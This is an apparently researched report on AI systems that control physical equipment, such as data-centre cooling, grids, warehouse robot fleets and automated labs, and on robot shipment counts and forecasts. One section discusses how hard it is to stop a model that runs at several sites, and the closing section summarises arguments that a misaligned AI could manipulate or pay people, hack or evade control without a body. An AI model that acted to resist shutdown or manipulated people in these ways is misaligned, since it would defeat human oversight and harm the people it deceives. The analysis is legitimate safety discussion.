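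In *Immobile Robots AI in the New Millennium*, Williams and Nayak (1996) gave the name "immobile robots", or immobots, to systems such as building energy systems, chemical plants, power grids and traffic systems. They expected immobots to hold models of their own workings and to reconfigure themselves through decades of autonomous operation. Thirty years later, the usual arrangement is more modest, with an AI system choosing target values and older automatic controllers working to reach them.

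AI could control many sites without new machinery. Isola extends the idea of cloud-controlled robots to any device on the internet, and large buildings have had networked controls for decades.

### How an AI system cools a data centre

A data centre is a building full of computers, and nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat. In a common design, chillers produce cold water, which cooling units beside each server room use to chill the air they blow towards the servers. Too little cooling can damage the servers or slow them down, and too much wastes power.

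*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best-documented live trials, which ran in a commercial data centre in China during 2024. Each cooling unit had its own conventional controller, which corrected differences between a temperature and its target without regard to the other units. The researchers put one AI system in charge of several units at once.

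Every two to five minutes, the system received about 80 readings of the temperature and humidity around the servers, the air and water temperatures at each cooling unit, and the servers' power use. It then chose a fan speed and a water-valve opening for each unit, for a total of 22 settings in a room with 11 units.

The system learned from the site's old records, because trial and error on live servers would have been too dangerous. One neural network learned to predict how temperatures change after a change of settings, using a built-in map of which sensors are near which units. A second learned to choose settings that earn a high score, with a penalty for straying far from anything in the records. The score was

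r = r₀ − β₁Σf³ − β₂Σln(1 + e^(T − T_max)) − β₃Σv − β₄Σln(1 + e^(L − L_max))

where f is each unit's fan speed, v its valve opening, L the temperature of the air leaving it, and T the temperature at each sensor in the cold aisles in front of the servers. The constant r₀ keeps the score positive, and the β values set how much each term matters.

The fan term is cubed because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so running it 10% slower saves 27% of its power. The logarithms turn the temperature limits into penalties that rise steeply as readings pass them. A sensor reading three degrees below the limit adds only 0.05 to the penalty before weighting, but a reading three degrees above adds 3.05. The trained system ran the fans slower and opened the valves slightly wider, a compromise that suits this formula.

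The data centre's operator let the system control only 4 of the 11 units in a room at first, then 6, and finally all of them. The researchers recorded no breach of the temperature limits in over 2,000 hours of operation.

In one room, the cooling units drew 37.2 kilowatts under the old controllers and 30.1 under full AI control, while the servers drew about 620 kilowatts both times. That is a saving of 19% for the cooling units but only about 1% for the whole room. The published savings of 14% to 21% also exclude the chillers and pumps, which may work slightly harder when the valves open wider. The two measurements were taken in May and late October, so the weather and water temperature may have differed. In a better comparison, the AI system and the old controllers ran the same four units in consecutive fortnights in summer, and the AI system was more efficient at every level of server load.

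### What followed Google's system

Google made this use of AI famous in 2016, when it introduced a system that recommended cooling settings for staff to carry out and reported cooling savings of up to 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised the claim because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it. Google's staff complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and asked whether the system could make the changes itself.

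By 2018, AI was controlling data centre cooling directly. According to DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, the software took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against the operators' safety rules. The data centre's own control system checked the instructions again before applying them, and staff could return to the old automatic rules at any time. The system was deliberately confined to a narrow range of settings, and energy savings averaged about 30%.

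MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) described the system's method as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count it as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, because it might have used predictive control, in which software forecasts the result of each option and picks the best. DeepMind's description of the system is consistent with both methods.

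Jim Gao, who led that work, later co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control to other data centres. Data centres that train AI now have to handle sudden surges in heat, because thousands of chips can go from idle to full power within seconds when a training job starts. A conventional controller responds only after the coolant warms up, which takes three to five minutes, and by then the chips may be slowing down to avoid damage. Phaidra's system monitors the power going into the racks and adjusts the cooling before the heat reaches the sensor. Phaidra (2026) reports that this cut the response delay to under ten seconds and reduced temperature overshoots by 75% to 80% in live tests, including at the cloud company CoreWeave. These are the vendor's own figures, but CoreWeave is extending the system across its liquid-cooled sites.

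Other operators give AI less authority. The data-centre company Aligned is installing Phaidra's Prism, which monitors instrument readings for early signs of faults but can't change any settings, according to Salivio's *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (2026). Meta has let AI set the airflow directly in one group of data centres since 2021, after training it in a simulator. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that fan energy use fell by 20% and water use by 4%.

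The savings look comparable until one asks what each percentage is a percentage of.

| System | AI's authority | What the percentage covers | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Advises | Cooling energy | Up to 40% |
| Google, 2018 | Acts within limits | Cooling energy | About 30% |
| Meta | Sets airflow | Supply fans at one group of sites | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Sets fans and valves | Cooling units in two rooms | 14–21% |
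| Zhang and colleagues | None yet | Cooling system, in simulation | Up to 4.09% |

The last row comes from *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, for which Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a digital twin, a detailed simulation matched to a real data centre. The simulation's estimate of the cooling plant's power was off by 1.86% on average, so a 4.09% saving is only about twice its typical error. The 25% saving described in Tkacik's *New software could cut cooling energy use by 25% in data centers* (2026) also comes from a virtual data centre. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from real installations has not kept up with the algorithms. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns operators that other sites' figures may be a poor guide to their own.

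How much energy AI control can save depends mostly on how wasteful the data center was. Engineers measure this by power usage effectiveness, the facility's total energy divided by the energy its computers use. Google reports an average of 1.09 for 2025, so for every 100 megawatts of computing, its sites use 9 for everything else. Even if all 9 went to cooling, a 40% cut in cooling energy would save only 3.3% of the total. At a site that uses 30% of its electricity for cooling, the same cut would save 12%. New hardware is also reducing the need for AI control. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes liquid-cooled chips that accept coolant at 45°C, which takes much less energy to supply than cold water.

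Operators have become warier of AI. Zhang and colleagues cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. Respondents worried that AI would make equipment fail in new ways and that nobody could see why it had made a decision.

### Office buildings and traffic lights

Offices are harder to cool efficiently than data centres because demand changes as people come and go. The survey of reinforcement learning describes live experiments in two commercial buildings with the equipment company Trane Technologies. The AI system set twelve target values and chose which machines to switch on. It did not replace the existing controllers, and it handed control back to them whenever it could find no safe action. The energy savings were about 9% in one building and 13% in the other, though evidence from two buildings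 is limited.

AI can control an area larger than a single building. A pilot in the United Arab Emirates will test Phaidra's software on data centres and on district cooling, which pipes cold water from a central plant to many buildings (WAM, *Ministry of Energy & Infrastructure, Khazna, Agility announce pilot*, 2026).

Traffic lights show how a simple device can limit a complicated one. Google's Green Light service studies driving patterns and recommends new signal timings, but a city engineer decides whether to use them. Other systems change the timings automatically as traffic arrives. In American signal cabinets, a separate monitor checks the lamps and sets the whole junction flashing if two conflicting directions show green together, regardless of the timing software's output. An AI system that took over the timings could cause long queues, but it could not give conflicting directions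 a green light together unless somebody also disabled the monitor.

### Electricity grids

A grid has to match supply to demand from second to second. The frequency of the alternating current falls when power stations produce too little and rises when they produce too much. Governors on the generators respond to these changes within seconds. A central program then adjusts the output of selected power stations every few seconds, and protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second. All this happens without a person's approval, but most of it follows fixed rules that engineers wrote and so involves no AI.

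On power grids, AI mostly gives advice. Grid operators use machine-learning models to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, and control room staff decide how to respond. In April 2025 PJM, the largest American grid operator, announced that it would use AI from Google and its sister company Tapestry to speed up the processing of applications to connect new power stations. This affects which power stations get built, but it doesn't give AI control of grid equipment. AI has more direct control over large batteries, where trading software decides when to charge and discharge. The battery's owner sets limits on the software, and the grid operator can order a change.

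Human authority to override an AI system is of little use in the fastest emergencies. On 28 April 2025, a chain of voltage rises and disconnections blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. The final collapse took less than a minute, too little time for control room operators to work out what was happening and stop it. Investigators did not blame AI, but the blackout shows that an AI system with direct control of a grid would need automatic limits, such as relays it can't command, as well as a person who is allowed to intervene.

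Data centres are also becoming equipment that a grid can control. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, software from Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by a quarter for three hours during high demand, by slowing or delaying less urgent work.

### One system for a warehouse fleet

Amazon's warehouses are the largest example of many machines under common direction. The company deployed its millionth robot in July 2025, when it had 1.56 million employees, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Many of the robots are low wheeled carriers that lift a set of shelves and bring it to a worker. The main problem is managing traffic when thousands of them share narrow aisles.

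Amazon's DeepFleet is a family of models trained on the movements of hundreds of thousands of its warehouse robots. *DeepFleet* (2025) compares four designs. One predicts each robot's next moves from the robots around it. Another treats the whole floor as a picture with every robot's position marked on it. The other two link the robots to the floor's layout in different ways, one of them by representing the floor as a network of connected points. The first design and the network design were the most promising. Both concentrate on what is happening near each robot, so a fleet can share one model without having a single view of the whole warehouse.

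DeepFleet's predictions help Amazon assign jobs and steer robots around likely congestion. Durham (2025), in *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets*, reports a 10% gain in the efficiency of robot deployments, while Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) describes the gain as 10% less travel time. Both figures come from Amazon. The AI acts without a person approving each movement, but within limits that include the robots' own obstacle sensors.

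People can stop a fleet of warehouse robots, but doing so is expensive. MIT News' *AI system keeps warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* explains that after a collision or a jam, a firm may have to shut an entire warehouse for hours while staff fix the problem. The article describes a learned controller that redirects robots as conditions change, which should make jams rarer but doesn't reduce the cost of a shutdown when one happens.

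Other Amazon systems have different degrees of authority. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) describes Project Eluna as advising the managers who run a site. Blue Jay, announced alongside it, coordinated several robot arms, but Amazon had stopped using it in operations by February 2026. A newer mobile robot takes instructions from workers in conversational language, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). Amazon runs eight robot systems together at its site in Shreveport, Louisiana, and processes their data in its cloud, so part of the control equipment may be in another state.

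A worker at a packing station has much less power over the system than a site manager. Brian Greenwood, a business professor at George Mason University quoted by Infobae, points out that a machine working beside people can set the pace of their work. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of trade unions, found higher injury rates at Amazon warehouses with robots than at those without. The coalition campaigns against Amazon's working conditions, and sites with robots may be busier, so the comparison doesn't show how many injuries the robots caused. The higher rates are still a reason to ask who can slow a system down, as well as who can switch it off.

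### Laboratories that run their own experiments

In an automated laboratory, a model proposes an experiment, machines carry it out, and the results go back to the model for the next round. The system's physical form consists of pipetting machines, incubators, furnaces and measuring instruments, often with robot arms or tracks to move samples between them.

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a project in which GPT-5 designed mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. Over six rounds, Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the best reduced the cost of making a test protein by 40%. A program checked each design first and rejected any that the equipment could not carry out. People prepared the chemicals and supervised the machines. GPT-5 chose the experiments by itself, but could use only ingredients that the staff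 had supplied.

An earlier project shows that an automated laboratory's measurements can be less reliable than its machinery. In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, all of them supposedly new. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the results from their X-ray patterns. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the patterns and argued that the software had misidentified many of the products and that none of the materials was new. Staff could have stopped the experiment at any time, but they would have seen no reason to, because the furnaces and robot arms were working as intended.

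### The data centre as the physical seat of a model

A chatbot has no body of its own, but it needs chips, electricity and cooling to run. For the largest models, these are in data centres, which keep a model running much as a heart and lungs keep a brain running. A chatbot normally has no access to the valves that cool its chips. If an operator gave it control of those valves, part of the building would become its body.

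According to International Energy Agency figures quoted in *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026), data centres of all kinds used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world total. The agency projects 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. These totals equal constant loads of 47 and 108 gigawatts. Phaidra bases its calculations on a one-gigawatt AI data centre. Running at full power all year, one such site would use 8.8 terawatt-hours, about 2% of what all data centres used in 2024.

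Better cooling may not reduce these totals. Phaidra advertises its system as a way to move power from cooling to computing, so a site with a fixed electricity supply would use as much power as before but run more chips.

A data center that draws a gigawatt is easy to find and can't be moved. Its operator can end a particular job, disconnect the network or cut the power to a row of racks, and the authorities can order a shutdown. Cutting the grid supply isn't enough by itself, because batteries and diesel generators take over, and someone has to switch those off as well.

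Stopping a model at one site also doesn't erase it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can start it again elsewhere. Companies routinely run the same model at several sites so that a fire or power cut at one doesn't interrupt the service, which also makes the model harder to stop. The need for suitable chips, and for people to supply and maintain them, limits a model more than its dependence on any one site.

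Shutting down a model also affects the equipment it controls remotely. Google's cooling controller ran in the cloud, and the data centres had local rules to fall back on. A hospital's ventilation or a city's traffic lights would also need a local fallback. Without one, operators would have a strong reason to keep a faulty model running.

### Does a grid controller have a body?

Suppose an AI system reads 10,000 meters on a power grid and can open or close 200 switches. Under the definition used here, its body is those meters and switches rather than the whole grid. The power stations that the system can't command are part of its surroundings, as the road is for a car.

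There is a good argument for calling an AI system the power grid's controller rather than calling the grid its body. The grid existed before the AI system and would keep running without it. Unlike an android's arm, the grid also has several other controllers, and a protective relay can disconnect a line against the system's orders. But this argument depends on people keeping the alternatives in working order. If the grid company let its experienced staff go and ran its lines so close to their limits that only the software could manage them, the AI system would no longer be optional, because removing it would cause a blackout even though the equipment was the same.

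The two descriptions suit different jobs. An engineer planning for a failure of the AI system should treat it as a removable controller and practise running the grid without it. A safety inspector should treat the switches as the AI system's body and list every one it can reach, including any that a software update might add. The list for Prism, the read-only system at Aligned, would be very short, because Prism has thousands of sensors but no actuators and can affect the building only by persuading staff to act.

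## How many machines of each form exist, and what forecasts say

The number of AI bodies is unknown because nobody keeps a list of all the valves, switches and motors that AI systems can control. The closest substitute is the robotics industry's annual count, which leaves out buildings, driverless taxis and most drones. Human-shaped machines are a very small part of that count.

### What the industry counted in 2025

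The figures below come from two September 2026 releases by the International Federation of Robotics, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* and *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*. The more exact industrial totals come from a Bulgarian news report, Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026).

| Kind of robot | Number in 2025 | Change on 2024 | Number per full-size humanoid sold |
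|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial, in operation | About 5.08 million | +9% | Not comparable |
| Industrial, newly installed | About 603,000 | +11% | 86 |
| Professional service, sold | Almost 250,000 | +24% | 36 |
| Transport and logistics robots within that total | 117,500 | +21% | 17 |
| Surgical, sold | 8,400 | +57% | 1.2 |
| Consumer, sold | 34.2 million | +37% | About 4,900 |
| Full-size humanoid, sold | About 7,000 | First count | 1 |

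Factories installed about 86 industrial robots for each of the 7,000 full-size humanoids sold. Installations rose from 542,000 in 2024, according to Reuters, and the increase alone was almost nine times the number of humanoids sold. New installations are a fairer comparison than the five million industrial robots in operation, which built up over many years, because humanoids have been on sale in any quantity for only a few. Using the five million would give a ratio of more than 700.

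These ratios are rough. The service-robot figures come from 238 suppliers, and the federation does not scale them up to the whole industry. Its humanoid figure covers only robots taller than 140 centimetres sold for professional use, and most humanoids shipped in 2025 were smaller or went to other buyers.

AI controls only some of these machines, and the releases do not count those separately. Most factory arms repeat scripted movements. MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, describes most robots in Chinese factories as fixed, single-purpose machines. The consumer robot counts include both vacuum cleaners that follow simple rules, such as turning when they bump into something, and ones that recognise objects such as socks.

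Many humanoids are not AI bodies either, because people often steer them remotely. The federation says the 7,000 humanoids it counts are meant for uses beyond research and entertainment. But its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many of them went to research institutions or to companies that use them to generate training data. Carmakers, among the earliest customers, had only single- or double-digit numbers in each plant.

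### Why tallies of humanoids disagree

Estimates of humanoid shipments in 2025 range from 7,000 to about 18,500, and those for the first half of 2026 vary even more. Most come from market research firms. TechNode (2026) reports Omdia's figure, and *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports IDC's. Counterpoint published its estimates in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* and a later release (Counterpoint Research, 2026). *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (WAM, 2026) uses numbers from Smart Analytics Global. Two Chinese industry bodies report much higher totals, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Global Times, 2026).

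| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International Federation of Robotics | About 7,000 | No figure |
| Omdia | About 13,000 | No figure |
| Counterpoint | 16,000 | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | About 18,500 | Nearly 25,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | No figure | 19,100 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | No figure | Over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone |
| Committee of 100 | No figure | Over 40,000 from China alone |

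Height explains much of the gap for 2025. IDC counted about 5,200 humanoids from AgiBot, the Chinese market leader, but only 1,300 of them were full-size, according to CGTN (2026). The G1, the best-selling model from its rival Unitree, is about 1.3 metres tall, so it also falls below the federation's limit.

Analysts' counts depend partly on what companies tell them and when. In early January, Omdia put Unitree's 2025 total at 4,200 humanoids. Two weeks later, Unitree announced that it had shipped more than 5,500. By June, Fortune (2026) was citing an Omdia figure of over 5,000.

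IDC's total for early 2026 is higher than Counterpoint's, but its figures for the largest makers are lower. Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026) lists IDC's figures by company, including 5,000 robots from Unitree and 400 from Galbot. Counterpoint's figures are more than 7,000 for Unitree and more than 1,100 for Galbot. IDC's ten largest makers account for about 17,300 robots, which leaves about 7,700 from smaller firms. Counterpoint attributes only about 3,100 to firms outside its top five.

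Some of those extra robots may be very small. Makers have begun selling cheap, small humanoids online for children's education and companionship, according to IT之家's *IDC：今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近 2.5 万台同比增长 432.1%，中国独占 1.9 万台* (2026). Including or excluding these products could change the total by thousands.

The Committee of 100's figure, released at the industry's own conference in Beijing, is harder to explain. AgiBot announced that it had made a total of 20,000 humanoids by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Omdia's count of AgiBot's shipments for 2025 and Counterpoint's for the next nine months add up to about 19,500, so the research firms cannot have missed many robots from the biggest maker. The extra robots in the committee's figure must come from other companies or from a looser definition.

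*Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives the same total that Counterpoint published ten days earlier, so its figure may not be a separate count.

The newest count, from Counterpoint on 4 December, puts humanoid shipments at over 16,000 between July and September and over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). If the last quarter matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000. On Counterpoint's figures, factories installed about 38 industrial robots for every humanoid shipped in 2025. The ratio would fall to about 12 in 2026, based on that projected total and the federation's forecast of 655,000 industrial installations.

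### What buyers use humanoids for

According to Smart Analytics Global, industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026. IDC found almost the reverse, with 69% going to research and education, performances and exhibitions, and government data-collection centres. The difference may come mostly from how the two firms define their categories. For example, AgiBot's small X2 is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots to entertain at events. IDC counts a robot rented out to dance under performances, but another analyst could reasonably count it as commercial.

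Counterpoint's breakdown is more useful because it separates factory work from the rest:

| Use in the first half of 2026 | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Entertainment, data production and research | Over 60% |
| Service and guidance, such as reception desks and shops | About 19% |
| Manufacturing | 13% |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% |

About 4,000 humanoids went to manufacturing and warehousing in six months. Factories probably installed more than 300,000 industrial robots in the same period, about 80 times as many. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from robots that serve the public, and AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 at one Chinese theme park chain by the end of the year. Factory and warehouse projects were still proofs of concept.

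The share of robots doing real-world work is rising, though, from about 16% in 2025 to around 30% in the first half of 2026, according to IDC. Applied to IDC's totals, those shares come to about 3,000 robots in all of 2025 and about 7,500 in the first six months of 2026.

### The forecasts and who makes them

Bank of America and Morgan Stanley earn money when companies sell shares and investors trade them, so both benefit from excitement about a new industry. IDC, Counterpoint, Omdia and Smart Analytics Global sell research to companies that make robots. Tesla's share price depends partly on hopes for Optimus, its humanoid robot. All of these companies have a reason to favour optimistic forecasts, though that doesn't make the forecasts wrong.

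| Forecaster | Shipments in 2026 | Later shipments | Yearly growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 90,000 | 1.2 million in 2030 | 1.9 times |
| Morgan Stanley, China only | 50,000 | 446,000 in 2030 | 1.7 times |
| Smart Analytics Global | About 60,000 | 500,000 in 2030 | 1.7 times |
| IDC | No figure | Over 750,000 in 2030 | 2.1 times from 2025 |
| Counterpoint | Over 50,000 | No figure | No figure |
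| Omdia | No figure | Over 1 million a year by the early 2030s | No figure |
| Tesla, its own output | No figure | 20,000 a week, in late 2027 at the earliest | No figure |

Forecasters have been raising their estimates for humanoid robots. Morgan Stanley forecast 28,000 for China in 2026 until it raised the figure this summer, according to Liao (2026), *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecast 510,000 a year worldwide by 2030, and IDC raised that forecast by about half in September.

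The forecasts also differ in what they count. According to a report carried by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), Morgan Stanley counts only sales to outside customers, which leaves out prototypes and robots that a company builds for its own use. A thousand Optimus robots working in Tesla's own factories would not be counted.

Elon Musk told investors in October that Tesla would need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week, or just over a million a year. At that rate, Tesla alone would make nearly as many humanoids a year as Bank of America expects from the whole world in 2030. Musk also said Tesla expects to start selling the robots to other companies around the end of 2027.

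Gartner, which sells advice to companies that buy technology, is the most sceptical. Sellers reports its prediction that through 2028 fewer than 100 companies will move humanoids past the experimental stage in manufacturing and supply chains, and fewer than 20 will deploy them in production. Shipments could still be large, since a few big firms could order thousands each and the prediction doesn't cover buyers outside those sectors, such as theme parks. The prediction is harder to reconcile with Counterpoint's earlier forecast that logistics, manufacturing and carmaking would account for 72% of installations in 2027.

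### How fast humanoids would have to grow

The time needed to reach a given level of sales is

years = ln(target / start) / ln(g)

where g is the number by which sales multiply each year. From 7,000 humanoids in 2025 to 600,000, roughly the number of industrial robots installed that year, is a factor of about 86. If sales double every year, this takes 6.4 years. If they triple, it takes about 4.

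The federation expects yearly installations of industrial robots to reach 806,000 in 2029, or about 7.5% growth a year from 2025. If that growth continues, yearly humanoid sales would match those of industrial robots after 7.2 years of doubling or 4.3 years of tripling. Starting from IDC's count of 18,500 humanoids instead of 7,000 shortens the doubling case by only 1.4 years, so the growth rate matters more than the disagreement over the current count. Even when yearly sales became equal, factories would still contain millions of older arms.

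Bank of America forecasts that annual humanoid shipments will rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, which means multiplying by about 1.9 each year. The 2026 figure already looks too high. By Counterpoint's count, makers would have to ship 52,000 humanoids in the last three months of the year to reach it, more than three times as many as in the previous three months. If the 2026 total is 54,000 instead, shipments would have to multiply by about 2.2 each year to reach 1.2 million by 2030.

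However, shipments of 90,000 in 2026 are quite possible by the Committee of 100's count. A shipment forecast can't be clearly proven wrong unless the forecaster also says which count will be used to check it.

Most of these growth rates are lower than recent ones. Going from 16,000 in 2025 to 54,000 in 2026 would be a 3.4-fold increase, so the forecasters already expect growth to slow markedly. Sustaining even the slower growth depends on makers getting the parts and customers finding enough for the robots to do.

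### Parts, and work done per robot

A humanoid has many more joints than a factory arm. If a humanoid needs 30 joint motors, not counting the hands, and a typical arm needs six, then 1.2 million humanoids would need 36 million motors, ten times as many as were needed for all the industrial robots installed in 2025. Factories can expand, but Musk has said that almost every part of Optimus is new and has no existing supply chain.

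Most available robot parts come from China. IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) reports that American makers such as Figure, Apptronik and Boston Dynamics depend on China for motors, actuators, batteries and rare-earth materials. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates wireless devices in the US, stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots. Previously approved models can stay on sale, and the rule exempts fixed industrial arms, road vehicles and aircraft.

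If the rule lasts until 2030, IDC projects that American demand that year will be below its earlier forecast by 18% for household cleaning robots, 43% for professional and commercial robots, and 58% for humanoids. IDC also expects no American company to mass-produce humanoids before the end of 2028. Musk's earliest date for 20,000 a week is about a year before that, so one of the two forecasts is probably wrong.

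Falling prices would help demand, but the evidence for them is mixed. IDC put the average price at about $37,000 in the first half of 2025 and $29,600 a year later, but its totals for all of 2025, about $440 million from 18,000 robots, give an average of about $24,000. The average depends heavily on how many small, cheap models makers sell, so it is a poor guide to the price of any particular robot.

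Customers will keep buying the robots only if they pay for themselves, and so far they work slowly. MERICS quotes an assessment that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". A robot that works at half speed for 16 hours a day does as much as a person does in eight. At that rate, Bank of America's 1.2 million humanoids would do the work of 1.2 million people each working an eight-hour shift, a small fraction of the world's factory workforce.

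The longest commercial trials cover narrow jobs:

- Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic containers at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. At sites belonging to the parts maker Schaeffler it moved about 25,000 with roughly 98% accuracy. If that figure means successful moves, about 500 went wrong.
- Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. That is roughly 390 parts per working day, on a five-day week.

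Sellers points out that 100,000 containers is a small volume for a large distribution centre. Agility charges about $500,000 for a trial in a customer's own operations, enough to buy about 17 humanoids at IDC's average price. Getting a robot to do useful work on a particular site can therefore cost far more than the robot itself.

The International Federation of Robotics says humanoids must match the cycle times, energy use and maintenance costs of ordinary automation to compete with it. A robot that greets visitors at a theme park doesn't have to meet those standards. Entertainment and reception are therefore an easier market to enter, but a less certain one, because the novelty can wear off. SoftBank's Pepper, a humanoid on wheels that greeted customers in shops, went on sale in Japan in 2015. The company made about 27,000 and stopped in 2020 because demand was weak.

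Humanoid sales also depend on government support, which may not last. Customers in China bought about 78% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. Data centres where robots practise tasks, many of them state-funded, remain important buyers. Once those centres have enough robots, private customers will have to buy more to keep sales from falling.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low. In April the research firm TrendForce predicted that China's humanoid robot output would grow 94% in 2026, according to I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*. MERICS estimates that China produced 12,800 humanoids in 2025, so 94% growth would bring the 2026 total to about 25,000. By IDC's count, Chinese makers shipped almost that many in the first half of 2026.

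Company targets, by contrast, have been too high. In January 2025 Musk said Tesla's internal plan called for about 10,000 Optimus robots that year, and that he expected at least several thousand. Omdia's figures show that Tesla shipped a few hundred at most. It may have built others for its own use, but nothing suggests it built thousands. This is a reason to trust the target of 20,000 a week less than the research firms' forecasts, which start from the number of robots already delivered.

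Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who doubts that humanoids will soon become dexterous, offers a better test because he dates his predictions and scores them in public. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about driverless cars, robots and AI, and space travel, and promised to score them every January until 2050. He was reacting to widespread optimism about driverless cars. Ford had announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in commercial service by 2021, but it had not done so when it closed its driverless-car venture in 2022.

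Most of Brooks's predictions say that something will happen no earlier than a certain year. Three bear on the forms that AI will take:

| Brooks's prediction in 2018 | Earliest date he gave | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major American city | 2032 | Waymo does very nearly this, with remote advice |
| A robot that gets around almost any American home, including stairs and clutter | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as an expensive product | Not yet reliable |
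| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | Not yet |

Brooks was right about the carmakers' timetable and too pessimistic about how soon taxis would follow. His record therefore supports scepticism about a date two or three years away, but gives much less reason to doubt one ten years away. Predictions like his also look accurate at first, because a claim that something won't happen before 2030 can be proved wrong in 2026 but not proved right, so a run of early successes shows little. Brooks also works on wheeled warehouse robots, which gives him an interest opposite to Tesla's.

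### Does better AI help humanoids most?

Humanoids have the fastest percentage growth. IDC reports that shipments rose 432% in the year to the first half of 2026, while the federation expects industrial installations to grow by 9% in 2026. Part of the difference is that a fast rate is much easier to achieve from a small base. Humanoids also benefit more from better AI, because without capable software they can do almost nothing that a customer would pay for. Better AI adds little to a welding arm, which is already useful for repeating one path.

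The same reasoning applies to other machines whose use has been limited by their software. Ekonomim's *Endüstriyel robotlara yoğun talep* reports IDC figures showing that shipments of four-legged industrial robots rose by 260.5% over the same period. These robots inspect power equipment and factories and help fight fires. More than 19,000 are in place, not counting robots for education, research or the home. The federation also expects AI to increase demand for industrial arms, because better vision and easier programming bring in customers who could not previously afford to set one up.

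AI models that control several kinds of robot would help wheeled robots with arms as much as humanoids. Gartner expects purpose-built wheeled robots to outperform humanoids in busy warehouses for now. Humanoids gain more from better AI only where customers need legs or, like theme parks, want a human appearance.

Sales figures may not show whether the market is moving toward legs or wheels. In January the Chinese company Galbot launched a two-armed robot on wheels for heavy factory and warehouse loads, and Counterpoint lists Galbot among the leading makers of humanoids. The number of robots counted as humanoids could keep rising as forecast even if buyers abandoned legs for wheels over the next few years.

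## Whether an AI needs a body to do large-scale harm

Most forecasts put humanoid sales at around a million or fewer in 2030, but many of the people most worried about AI think the danger has little to do with robots. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a superhuman AI with the wrong goals "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection". The institute, a think tank, points out that people control tigers by being smarter, not stronger. Even if robots were impossible to build, a rich and clever AI could pay or manipulate people to do work whose purpose they didn't know.

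The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which lists hacking, persuasion, research and making money among an AI's possible "cognitive superpowers". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeated the warning in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

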